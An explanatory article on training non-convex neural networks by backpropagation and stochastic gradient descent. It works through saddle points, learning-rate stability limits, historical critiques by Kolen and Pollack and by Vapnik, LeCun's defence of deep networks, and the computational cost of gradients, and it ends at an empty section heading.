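# Training non-convex models by backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent: doubts about robustness and success at scale

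## How neural networks are trained, and what makes the problem non-convex

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels or passages of text with the word that comes next. Nearly all present-day networks, including the largest language models, get their weights by the same basic method, which makes a very large number of small corrections to them.

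### The training loop

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how far the network's outputs are from their targets. For numerical predictions, the loss is often the average squared difference between output and target. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. For a given dataset and network, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height.

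The gradient is the list of slopes of this landscape, one slope per weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose and the network does not learn.

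An exact gradient requires a pass over every training example, which is too expensive when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample, a mini-batch:

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summed over the examples i in B

B is the mini-batch, |B| the number of examples in it, and ℓᵢ the loss on example i. The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy, and a single step can make the total loss worse, which is why Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer call "descent" a bit of a misnomer in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Large models mostly use variants of this rule, such as Adam and Muon, which modify the gradient before each step. "Plain SGD" means the rule above.

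Backpropagation computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. It applies the chain rule of calculus (the slope of a function of a function is the product of the two slopes) from the network's output back to its input. Estimating each slope separately, by nudging one weight, running the network again and recording how much the loss changed, would take about a billion runs per step for a network with a billion weights.

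In the forward pass the program runs the network on an example and stores what every unit produced. In the backward pass it starts at the output and computes, for each unit there, how fast the loss changes with that unit's summed input. Call this quantity δ. The program then works back one layer at a time, and for a hidden unit j it computes

δⱼ = σ′(zⱼ) · Σ wₖⱼ · δₖ, summed over the units k in the next layer

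where wₖⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to k, and σ′(zⱼ) is the slope of unit j's own non-linear function at its summed input zⱼ. The slope for any one weight is then the δ of the unit it leads into, times the stored output of the unit it comes from. The saving comes from reuse: each layer's δ values come directly from those of the layer after it.

A network with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is 1, a single hidden unit multiplies it by w1, and the output unit multiplies the result by w2, with no non-linear function. The output is then w1·w2. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is (w1·w2 − 1)²/2.

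With w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.25, the forward pass gives a hidden value of 2, an output of 0.5, an error of −0.5 and a loss of 0.125. In the backward pass, the slope for w2 is the error times the hidden value, −0.5 × 2 = −1. The error passes back through w2 to the hidden unit as −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, which is also the slope for w1 because the input is 1. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w1 to 2.0125 and w2 to 0.35, raising the output to about 0.70 and reducing the loss to about 0.044.

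In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented backpropagation as a way for hidden units to form useful new features, which earlier, simpler methods such as the perceptron's learning rule did not offer. Backpropagation only computes the gradient, but how the loss changes during training depends on the steps taken, the shape of the loss landscape and the starting point.

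Practitioners draw a network's starting weights at random, and the order of the training examples is usually random too. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so that someone with the same seed and settings can repeat a run, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Seeds also serve as an experimental control. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) at 56 learning rates and repeated the whole sweep with three seeds. All the runs under one seed shared both their starting weights and their data.

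In the dispute over this training method, robustness means how reliably training gives a good result when the starting weights, random seed, hyperparameters or numerical precision change. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a separate subject, a trained model's resistance to inputs altered to fool it.

### Convexity, and how two weights break it

For convex problems, much of this robustness can be proved. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so a bowl shape is convex but an egg carton shape is not. For a convex loss, every local minimum (a point with no lower point in its immediate surroundings) is also a global minimum, the lowest value anywhere. If there were a lower point elsewhere, the straight line from the local minimum to that point would slope downward from the start. The graph cannot rise above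 this line, so there would be lower points right next to the local minimum, which contradicts its definition.

Bandeira and colleagues also prove a bound on how fast gradient descent converges when the loss is convex and its slope does not change too abruptly. After k steps with a small enough learning rate η, the loss exceeds its lowest value by at most D²/(2kη), where D is the distance from the starting point to a minimum. The starting point affects this bound only through D, so a poor start can slow training but can't make it settle at a higher loss. Linear regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine, a classifier that was a main rival of neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, all have convex losses.

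A neural network's loss stops being convex as soon as layers of weights multiply each other. In the two-weight network, if w2 is fixed at 1, the loss is (w1 − 1)²/2, which is a convex parabola. If both weights can vary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of 0, because the two minus signs cancel. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The loss there is above the straight line joining the two solutions, which stays at 0, so the loss is not convex.

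The loss of a larger network is non-convex for much the same reason. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has many equivalents. If the loss were convex, averaging two settings that differ only by such a swap would give a loss no higher than theirs. But averaging makes the two swapped units identical, and a network that needed both of them usually gets worse.

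At the midpoint (0, 0), the two slopes of the loss, (w1·w2 − 1)·w2 and (w1·w2 − 1)·w1, are both zero, so it is a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero. It isn't a minimum, because the loss falls when w1 and w2 move away from zero while staying equal. The loss rises when they move away as opposites, with w1 = −w2. A stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point.

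What a run does near this saddle depends on its start. Take a learning rate of 0.5.

The first step from (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.49, moves both weights to 0.1495. Progress is slow at first because the slopes near the saddle are small. After four steps, both weights are about 0.47 and the loss is still 0.30. Progress then speeds up, and after nine steps both weights are within 0.00001 of 1.

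From (0.1, −0.1), the output is −0.01, which is too low. The fastest way to improve it locally is to shrink both weights toward zero, and each step roughly halves them. After ten steps, both are within 0.0001 of zero, so the run has gone straight to the saddle point and the loss stays at 0.5.

Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) stays there, because both slopes are zero and so every step has length zero. Setting all starting weights to zero is a standard choice in other kinds of optimisation, but in neural networks that point is often a saddle, as Kakade warns students in *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more*.

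A small change to the bad start at (0.1, −0.1) can let the run escape the saddle. Near the saddle, each step multiplies the sum w1 + w2 by about 1.5 and the difference w1 − w2 by about 0.5. A sum of exactly zero stays zero, but a sum that is off by a thousandth grows until the run escapes. A start at (0.1, −0.099) reaches (1, 1) after about 22 steps, and a start at (0.1, −0.101) goes to (−1, −1). *Get rich quick* (2024) shows the same geometry in a somewhat larger two-layer model, where a surface divides the possible starts into two basins of attraction and only starts exactly on the surface go to the saddle.

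A random draw has probability zero of landing exactly on such a surface. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this. It proves that, with random starting weights and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent almost surely does not converge to any given saddle that has at least one direction of downward curvature. The theorem does not bound how long the escape takes. In the example, starting one thousandth away from the dividing line takes more than twice as many steps as starting at (0.1, 0.1).

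The two-weight loss is non-convex, but it has no bad local minima, meaning points that are lower than all their surroundings but clearly worse than the best reachable loss. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analyses this kind of loss exactly. Every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle point from which the loss can still decrease. A non-convex loss can have bad local minima, but it doesn't have to.

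Without convexity, the proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum no longer applies. For a suitably chosen learning rate, the general theorem guarantees only that gradient descent will reach a point where the gradient is small. Kakade shows that in at least one of the first k steps, the squared length of the gradient is at most of order 1/k, or of order 1/√k for SGD with a learning rate that shrinks over time. Such a point may be close to a global minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle, and it is generally hard to tell which.

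### Curvature and the limit on the learning rate

These results all require a learning rate that is not too large. The two-weight network also shows that the limit depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as one moves in a given direction. Curvature is higher across a narrow ravine than across a broad valley.

Consider a loss with a single weight x and curvature a, so that L = a·x²/2, with its minimum at 0. The slope at x is a·x, and one step of gradient descent gives

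x ← x − η·a·x = (1 − η·a)·x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η·a. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and a means η < 2/a. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each principal direction of curvature, and the steepest direction sets the limit on the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1, which makes the limit 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along the steep direction by −0.8, and the run converges. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2 and the run diverges, even though the gentle direction alone would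 converge at any rate below 2. The limit also slows progress along the gentle direction, where a rate of 0.09 closes only 9% of the remaining distance per step.

The minima of the two-weight loss form a curved valley, the set of all points with w1·w2 = 1. If a small displacement from one of these minima adds p to w1 and q to w2, the output changes by about w2·p + w1·q, so the loss becomes about (w2·p + w1·q)²/2. This is zero for a displacement along the valley floor. Straight across the valley, where p and q are in proportion to w2 and w1, a displacement of length s raises the loss to about (w1² + w2²)·s²/2, so the curvature in that direction is w1² + w2².

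At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, and the limit on the learning rate is 1. At (3, 1/3) the curvature is 9 + 1/9, about 9.1, and the limit is about 0.22. Both points give the same output and zero loss, but gradient descent with the learning rate of 0.5 that worked well above could not settle at the second. Every minimum in the valley has a curvature of at least 2, so none is stable at a learning rate above 1.

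A learning rate above the limit at one minimum does not have to ruin the run. By Liang and Montúfar's exact formula, nearly every run that starts right beside (3, 1/3) still reaches some minimum as long as the learning rate is below about 0.44, twice the local limit. Between 0.22 and 0.44, the run leaves the steep part of the valley and settles where it is flatter. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues had already found the same two thresholds, 2 and 4 divided by the initial curvature, in a wide network of this form with target 0 (*The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, 2020). The loss can jump before the run settles. In Farid's run from near (1.6, 0.4), with a learning rate of 0.95, it rises tenfold within two steps and then falls to zero, a small-scale version of the loss spikes that trouble large training runs.

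Training also becomes less robust to the choice of initial weights at the largest learning rate those weights tolerate. Liang and Montúfar prove that, at this rate, arbitrarily small changes to the initial weights can lead training to minima with very different weights, or to the saddle point.

Real networks operate close to this limit. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. This curvature tended to rise to 2/η and then hover at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches. With mini-batches, the curvature does not level off at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly. The standard proof that gradients shrink to zero does not cover training this close to the limit, because it assumes a learning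 rate of at most 1 divided by the largest curvature, half the limit derived above. On the image dataset that Cohen and colleagues examined most closely, learning rates small enough to stay clear of the limit made training unreasonably slow.

For networks of practical size, the general guarantee is weak and often does not cover the way people train them. In a 2007 talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun conceded that stochastic gradient "has no good theoretical guarantees" but called the evidence that it works better "overwhelming". The largest models of 2026 are still trained with methods derived from stochastic gradient descent.

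## The critics' case that this kind of training is unreliable

The criticism began as a response to the 1986 paper on backpropagation, in which Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, the network "very rarely gets stuck" in local minima much worse than the global minimum. They acknowledged that the loss may have local minima, so gradient descent "is not guaranteed to find a global minimum". But they had seen networks get stuck in poor minima only when the networks had just enough connections for the task, and they thought a few more connections would open paths around the barriers.

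Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations*, describe teaching networks exclusive-or (XOR) hundreds of times. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and it is the classic small task that needs hidden units. Training failed twice, both times in a network with two hidden units and no direct connections from inputs to output. In both cases the network got two of the four patterns right and gave 0.5 for the other two, and further training only made the weights larger. Training escaped this local minimum when the learning rate was 0.5 or more instead of 0.25. The group did not know how often such minima occur, but judged from experience that they were "quite rare".

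### Kolen and Pollack's failures on exclusive-or

Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, objected that this claim rested on experience alone, and only with a narrow range of starting weights. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output on XOR. It has nine weights, counting each unit's bias as a weight on a constant input of 1.

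They drew the starting weights uniformly at random between −ρ and ρ, trying 19 values of ρ from 0.1 to 10. They tested each value with two learning rates, 1 and 2, and three settings of momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Each of the 114 combinations had between 8 and 8,355 runs. A run succeeded if all four outputs reached the correct side of 0.5 within 50,000 passes through the examples.

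Failures were rare when ρ was 0.5 or less, which was the usual choice at the time. For ρ between 2 and 4, the failure rate varied from 5 to 50 percent. Very large weights slow training because they push the hidden units onto the flat ends of their sigmoid, an S-shaped function, where the slope is close to zero. Kolen and Pollack argued that this effect could not explain the failures at ranges as modest as 2 to 4.

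To see which starting weights lead to failure, they fixed seven of the nine weights and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Each map shows 40,000 runs, shaded by how quickly they succeeded, with black for those that had not succeeded after 200 passes. The border between success and failure is intricate, and enlarging part of it reveals more structure, as in a fractal. They also mapped runs of a slightly larger network with different learning rates and momentum, and small changes in either setting could also decide whether a run succeeded. Researchers have since drawn similar fractal maps for more modern networks.

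They found the same sensitivity with the easier function OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. They sorted the final networks by the signs of their nine weights and found 37 different sign patterns. In an area where training had not yet succeeded, these patterns still formed a mosaic when neighbouring starting points differed by only 0.000016. Networks with different sign patterns can be equally good, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. The OR maps therefore show more about which solution a run finds than about how good it is.

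Kolen and Pollack traced the fractal borders to training's multiple solutions, finite step size and non-linear update rule. They compared a run to the motion of a particle among many attracting bodies, where the particle may not take a simple path to any of them. On this view, Rumelhart and colleagues had seen so few failures because they always started inside the "eye of the storm".

Kolen and Pollack said this means "nothing at all" to engineers, because anyone can copy a good set of weights once someone has found it. But it matters a great deal to scientists, who need the starting weights to check another researcher's claim that a network can learn some task, or that it learns the way people do. Kolen and Pollack wanted researchers to specify those weights precisely in their papers or file them "in a public scientific database".

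The experiments are strong evidence that training is sensitive to its starting conditions, but weaker evidence that it gets trapped. A run counted as failed if it did not finish within a set number of passes. That limit was only 200 for the maps, compared with 50,000 in the first experiment, so many of the black points may be runs that were slow rather than trapped. The XOR maps also used learning rates of 2.75 to 3.5, at least eleven times the 0.25 that Rumelhart and colleagues seldom exceeded. The first experiment also suggests a simple remedy, starting with small weights.

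Mathematicians disagreed about whether this network has any local minima on XOR. Hamey argued that it has none in *XOR Has No Local Minima* (1998). Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers set out to describe all of them in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999), using a definition that also counts points on a level stretch with nothing lower nearby. For a simpler network, with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996) proves that every stationary point is either a perfect solution or a saddle point, and that training reaches a solution with probability one.

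Training runs can stall for a long time without being at a local minimum. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that every stationary point of a network produces lines of stationary points in a network with one more hidden unit. Copying a hidden unit with its incoming weights and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies leaves the output unchanged, however the weight is split, and all the slopes remain zero. So a network with two hidden units has stationary points matching all those of a network with one, which can't solve XOR without direct connections from input to output.

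A larger experiment also partly supported the critics. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, generated data from a random network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on it. Zero loss was possible at every size, since a copy of the original network would achieve it. They trained each size from ten random starts, for 500,000 updates per run, and no run reached zero loss. They addressed this result to a field in which, according to a remark they quote from the statistician Leo Breiman, "almost none of the neural net people" seemed worried about local minima.

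But the runs missed only narrowly. With 2,000 training examples, the normalised squared error was at most about 0.0025. Networks with 40 hidden units came closest on average, although 10 units would have been enough. This result fits Rumelhart and colleagues' remark about extra connections.

### Training sets built to trap gradient descent

It is hard to tell by experiment whether training is stuck in a local minimum or only progressing slowly, so some critics turned to proof. In *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, Sontag and Sussmann (1989) gave a counterexample to what they called folk knowledge, that a network without hidden units has no bad local minima. Their network has a single sigmoid unit with four weights and a threshold, and is trained on squared error with 125 examples whose inputs and targets are all 1 or −1.

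A sum of convex functions is convex, but with a sigmoid the squared error on each example is not convex, so the total error can have several separate minima. Sontag and Sussmann chose examples so that different groups of them favour weights that are far apart, and then proved that one of the resulting minima is local but not global. The training set is rather artificial. Five of the input patterns each appear fifteen times with one label and once with the opposite label, so no weights can fit all the data. Sontag and Sussmann thought it "entirely possible" that real problems are free of such pathologies.

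Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed how quickly the number of local minima can grow. In one of their cases, a neuron has a single weight w and is trained on two examples. Its output is the logistic function of w times the input, a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1. The first example has input 10 and target 0.55, and the second has input 0.7 and target 0.25.

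The first example's error is lowest at w = 0.02, and the second's is lowest at about w = −1.57. Near −1.57, the unit's output for the first example is so close to 0 that small changes in w make no difference to that example's error, so the total error also has a local minimum there. The total squared error is about 0.30 at that minimum and about 0.06 at the best point, with a barrier of 0.32 between them. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 therefore ends at a loss nearly five times the lowest possible.

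Each additional example, if its input is of a suitably different size, adds a dip where the other examples' losses are flat, so n examples can give n local minima. With d weights, each weight can have its own n/d examples, in which the inputs to all the other weights are zero. The total loss is then a sum of d losses that each depend on one weight, so every combination of their local minima is a local minimum of the total. This gives (n/d)^d local minima, with n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs each can give 25.

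Auer and colleagues also proved that a single unit of this kind has no bad local minima if some setting of the weights fits all the examples exactly. If no setting does, replacing squared error with cross-entropy removes the bad minima for a single logistic unit, because the loss is then convex. Cross-entropy is now the usual loss for classification, so this particular problem is easy to avoid. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data ever produce so many minima.

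Neither of these constructions covers a network with hidden units that could fit its data perfectly. Gori and Tesi (1992) gave a simple example of such a network in which backpropagation can still get stuck. A demonstration program, vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, reproduces a related example from Bianchini and Gori. The example adds a fifth pattern to XOR, with both inputs at 0.5 and a target of 0, and with two hidden units the loss then has several local minima. According to the program's notes, using more than two hidden units quickly improves training. Gori and Tesi also proved that, under certain conditions on the network, backpropagation converges to a solution if a straight boundary separates the classes, but hidden units are unnecessary in that case.

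*Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) reports that no example of a bad "finite" local minimum in a sigmoid network was widely known, and that researchers did not agree on whether one could exist. "Finite" excludes cases like the XOR failure of 1985, where the weights kept growing. But Sontag and Sussmann's minimum is finite, and their proof for the simplest sigmoid network had been in print for 27 years.

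### What the theory guarantees

Critics could also point out that no general theorem rules these outcomes out. The proof behind the small-gradient guarantee shows why that guarantee cannot.

Suppose that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and that the learning rate η is at most 1/β. A step of gradient descent from a point with gradient g then lowers the loss by at least η·|g|²/2. The total fall can't exceed L₀ − L*, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If every gradient in the first k steps were long, the run would use up more than this gap. So for at least one of those steps

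|g|² ≤ 2(L₀ − L*)/(ηk).

Noise spoils part of each SGD step, so the learning rate has to shrink, and the guaranteed bound on the squared gradient length falls only as 1/√k after k steps. Guaranteeing a gradient ten times shorter takes 100 times as many steps with exact gradients, but 10,000 times as many with SGD. Adaptive methods such as Adam often do better in practice, but Bandeira and colleagues note that these methods complicate the guarantees.

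The argument holds however high the loss is where the run ends, so the trap at w = −1.57 satisfies the theorem as well as the global minimum does. Kakade gives a starker example, a network in which the sums going into the hidden units are always negative, so every unit outputs zero for every input. The network is at a stationary point even though its output doesn't depend on its input. Kakade calls it "entirely plausible" that training gets stuck at saddle points or plateaus, but adds that the loss there is sometimes reasonable.

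A much stronger theorem covering all networks and all data is unlikely. Kolen and Pollack cited Blum and Rivest's proof that training even a three-node network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems thought to be hard.

### Vapnik's objection and the convex alternative

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine, saw these weaknesses as a reason to use a different kind of model. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), he lists three problems with backpropagation. First, the loss has many local minima, and how good a minimum training finds depends on many factors, especially the initial weights, which people choose by rules of thumb. Second, convergence is slow. Third, someone has to choose the sigmoid's steepness, which involves a tradeoff between accuracy and speed.

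Vapnik therefore concluded that neural networks are "not well-controlled learning machines", though he granted that they give good results in many applications. His *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) states more sharply that success in minimising the training error "depends in many respects on the art of the researcher".

Vapnik's theory bounds a model's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a second term. This term grows with the capacity of the model class and shrinks as the number of examples grows. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. The designer of a neural network fixes the capacity by choosing the architecture, then relies on backpropagation to make the training error small, which it may fail to do. A support vector machine holds the training error fixed, at zero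 in the simplest case, and minimises the capacity term by solving a convex problem.

Take examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, and a classifier that uses the sign of w·x − b. Among all choices of w and b for which

yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) ≥ 1 for every example i,

the support vector machine picks the one with the smallest |w|². The nearest examples lie at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so this choice gives the widest possible margin between the classes. A wide margin keeps the capacity low even when the inputs have a very large number of dimensions. Since |w|² is a convex bowl and the constraints are linear, there is a single solution, and it does not depend on a random start. If no boundary separates the classes, the method allows some violations, at a price that the user sets.

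Kernels extend this to curved boundaries. The best w turns out to be a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which αᵢ is zero except for the examples that fix the margin, the support vectors. Both the optimisation and the finished classifier use the inputs only through their inner products, xᵢ·x. One can therefore replace each inner product with a kernel K(xᵢ, x), a similarity function that equals an inner product in some much larger space of features, without ever computing those features. The classifier becomes the sign of

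f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) − b.

XOR is small enough to solve this way by hand. With the inputs written as −1 and 1 and the kernel K(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)², each of the four examples has a kernel value of 9 with itself and 1 with each of the others. By symmetry all four αᵢ are equal and b is zero, and placing every example exactly on the margin requires 8α = 1. The sum then simplifies to f(x) = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Kolen and Pollack's networks could fail on this task because of their starting weights, which this method does not have.

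Vapnik's book also reports a practical advantage for support vector machines in recognizing handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, using 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images. Support vector machines with a polynomial kernel misclassified 4.0% of the test images, compared with 5.1% for LeNet 1, a five-layer neural network designed for the task, and 5.9% for the best two-layer network.

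A support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel is a two-layer network whose hidden units are the support vectors. It misclassified 84 images (4.2%), while the best ordinary two-layer network misclassified 118. This comparison comes closest to a direct test of the critics' point, because the two models have the same form but get their weights differently. However, they may also differ in size, and the support vector machine maximises the margin, so avoiding local minima may not explain the gain.

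The user of a convex kernel method still has to choose the kernel and the penalty for violations. The kernel also fixes the features in advance, whereas a neural network learns them. In a 2007 talk, LeCun responded to this preference for convex methods.

This complaint still appears in textbooks. Bandeira and colleagues write that gradient descent is usually discouraged in classical numerical optimisation, "often for good reason": it can be slow, is sensitive to the step size and starting point, and "can easily get stuck in saddle points and local extrema". They explain that people still train neural networks with it because a rough solution or a local minimum is enough in many applications, and because a method that needs only gradients copes better with very large datasets.

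## The defenders' case that non-convex models are worth it and cheap to train

By 2007 convex methods dominated much of machine-learning research. In that year's talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun, who had trained networks to read handwriting since the 1980s, complained that the field was suffering from "acute convexivitis". He defended neural networks despite the missing guarantees, arguing that hard tasks such as vision and speech need models with many layers, and that such models inevitably have non-convex losses. He thought the trade-off worthwhile because a suitable model that is only roughly optimised can beat an unsuitable one at its exact optimum.

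### Why use many layers

Kernel machines and networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes, provided they are large enough. LeCun answered the objection that this makes more layers unnecessary by saying that these theorems do not give the required size.

One of his examples is parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its N inputs are 1. With two inputs, it is XOR. A tree of two-input XOR gates computes parity with N − 1 gates in about log₂ N layers. A two-layer circuit that lists every input pattern with output 1 needs one gate per pattern, or 2^(N−1) gates. For 16 inputs, the tree needs 15 gates, while the two-layer circuit needs 32,768 just to list the patterns.

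This example is about logic gates, and a unit in a neural network can compute more than a gate can. A network with one hidden layer of N units can compute parity, so the example illustrates the advantage of depth but doesn't prove it for networks. It also shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

*Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) applied the argument to kernel machines. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel scores a new image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from stored training images. Shifting a high-contrast image by one pixel changes many pixel values, so the shifted image may need a stored example of its own. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of ways an object can vary, such as position, angle and lighting. A layered network can learn simple features once and reuse them in many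 combinations.

Learning the features means training several layers together, which makes the loss non-convex. But LeCun argued that avoiding non-convexity often takes more computation, because convex methods can require a far larger model or a training time that grows with the square or cube of the number of examples. He added that even support vector machines had become faster and more accurate when Collobert, Bottou and Weston gave them a non-convex loss in 2006.

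### A kernel machine and a network on the same images

LeCun's most striking evidence came from photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The training images show 25 of the toys and the test images show the other 25. In the harder jittered-cluttered version of the dataset, the toys vary in position, size, angle and brightness and appear against cluttered backgrounds. This version adds a sixth category containing only background, and has 291,600 training examples and 58,320 test examples.

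A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel misclassified 43.3% of the test examples, while a convolutional network misclassified 7.8%. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Bengio and LeCun give slightly different figures for the network, along with training times converted to minutes on a single 1 GHz processor:

| Model | Test error | Training time (minutes) |
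|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 43.3% | 10,944 |
| Convolutional network, 1 pass through the data | 16.4% | 420 |
| Convolutional network, 5 passes | 7.5% | 2,100 |
| Convolutional network, 14 passes | 7.2% | 5,880 |

After a single pass, the network's error was well under half the support vector machine's, in about one twenty-sixth of the training time. On an easier version with centred toys and plain backgrounds, its error was about half the support vector machine's (6.0% against 11.6%) after nearly the same training time.

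These results support LeCun's claim about suitable models, but they do not isolate the effect of non-convexity. Convolutional filters are designed for objects that can appear anywhere in an image, whereas the support vector machine received only raw pixels. Among methods without built-in knowledge of images, Bengio and LeCun list a 1.4% error rate for a support vector machine on the MNIST handwritten digits, slightly lower than for ordinary networks with one hidden layer (1.6%) or two (1.53%). Convolutional networks reached 0.7 to 0.8%. So the large gain came from an architecture that suits images, and training that architecture is a non-convex problem.

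The ranking also depended on the network and the task. In Vapnik's comparison on postal digits, a support vector machine had beaten an earlier convolutional network.

Convex and non-convex methods can also work together. When Bengio and LeCun replaced the trained network's last layer with a support vector machine, a convex method, the error on the cluttered images fell to 5.9%. The support vector machine did well once it could use features learned by non-convex training.

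### What LeCun conceded

LeCun acknowledged that gradient descent is unreliable for small networks, particularly when a network has "just the right size to learn the problem". He illustrated this with a network of the same shape as the two-weight example. It only has to reproduce the numbers 0.5 and −0.5, but its loss surface still has saddle points and flat spots. He expected the surface to be "horrible" for networks with many narrow layers and "not too bad" for those with a few wide ones.

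His remedy was to make the network much larger than necessary and then regularise it by adding a penalty or other constraint that discourages overfitting. He reported that large networks give "very consistent results" because many of their local minima are equivalent. Rumelhart and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about extra connections. The slides include no measurements of this consistency, and later work has tested how width affects local minima.

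Bengio and LeCun conceded that training deep networks from random starting weights often appears to get trapped in poor local minima or plateaus, and that deep networks had often done no better than shallow ones. Convolutional networks seemed to avoid this problem, but they had "no definitive explanation" for why. LeCun wrote in *End-to-End Learning* that backpropagation alone "can't handle more than a few layers". At the time, he and Bengio hoped to get around this limit by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data, to give backpropagation a better starting point.

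LeCun also responded to the suspicion that only he could make such networks work by citing Mike O'Neill, who had published his own handwriting-recognition network on a website for programmers. This one case is weak evidence against Vapnik's complaint that success depends on the researcher's art, but it does show that someone else could learn the skill.

### What a gradient costs

The defenders also made an argument about computation, and they had a theorem to support this one. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for every weight using a small, fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the network.

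The multiple comes from counting multiplications. In an ordinary layer, the forward pass takes one multiplication per weight. The backward pass takes two, one to pass δ back through the weight and one to get the weight's own slope. Together, the two passes therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. Adding weights makes both passes longer, but the ratio stays the same.

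Finite differences, the obvious alternative to backpropagation, estimates the gradient by nudging one weight at a time. It takes one run with the original weights and another for each weight. The estimate is also inexact, because the curvature of the loss causes error when the nudge is large and rounding causes error when it is tiny.

Suppose a network has a billion weights and uses each of them once per example. A forward pass takes a billion multiplications, and computing the gradient by backpropagation takes about three billion in total. Computing it by finite differences takes a billion and one forward passes, or about 10¹⁸ multiplications, which is over 300 million times as many. If a forward pass takes a millisecond, backpropagation takes about three milliseconds, while finite differences take more than eleven days, and 100,000 training steps with them would take over 3,000 years.

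The cheap gradient principle applies to any function that a program computes in differentiable steps, not only to neural networks. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the general bound: computing a gradient takes less than six times as many operations as computing the function, and typically two to three times. In a *DiffSharp* (2015) benchmark on a function from physics, the ratio of running times approached 2 as the number of variables grew. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits Phil Wolfe with the observation behind the principle. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, traces a Russian line of research on the same idea to 1984.

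The principle depends on applying the chain rule backwards, from output to input. Applying it from input to output also gives exact slopes, but each pass yields the slope for only one weight or one direction of change. For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the forward method takes on the order of n passes and the backward method on the order of m. A training loss has a single output, while its inputs are the weights, which may number in the billions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore treats the backward method as the universal choice for training networks.

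Backpropagation is less efficient with memory than with computation. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the program has to store or recompute them. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

Each training step takes little compute when the gradient does, whether or not the loss is convex. But the total compute depends on the number of steps and the number of examples per step.

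### Why rough optimisation can be enough

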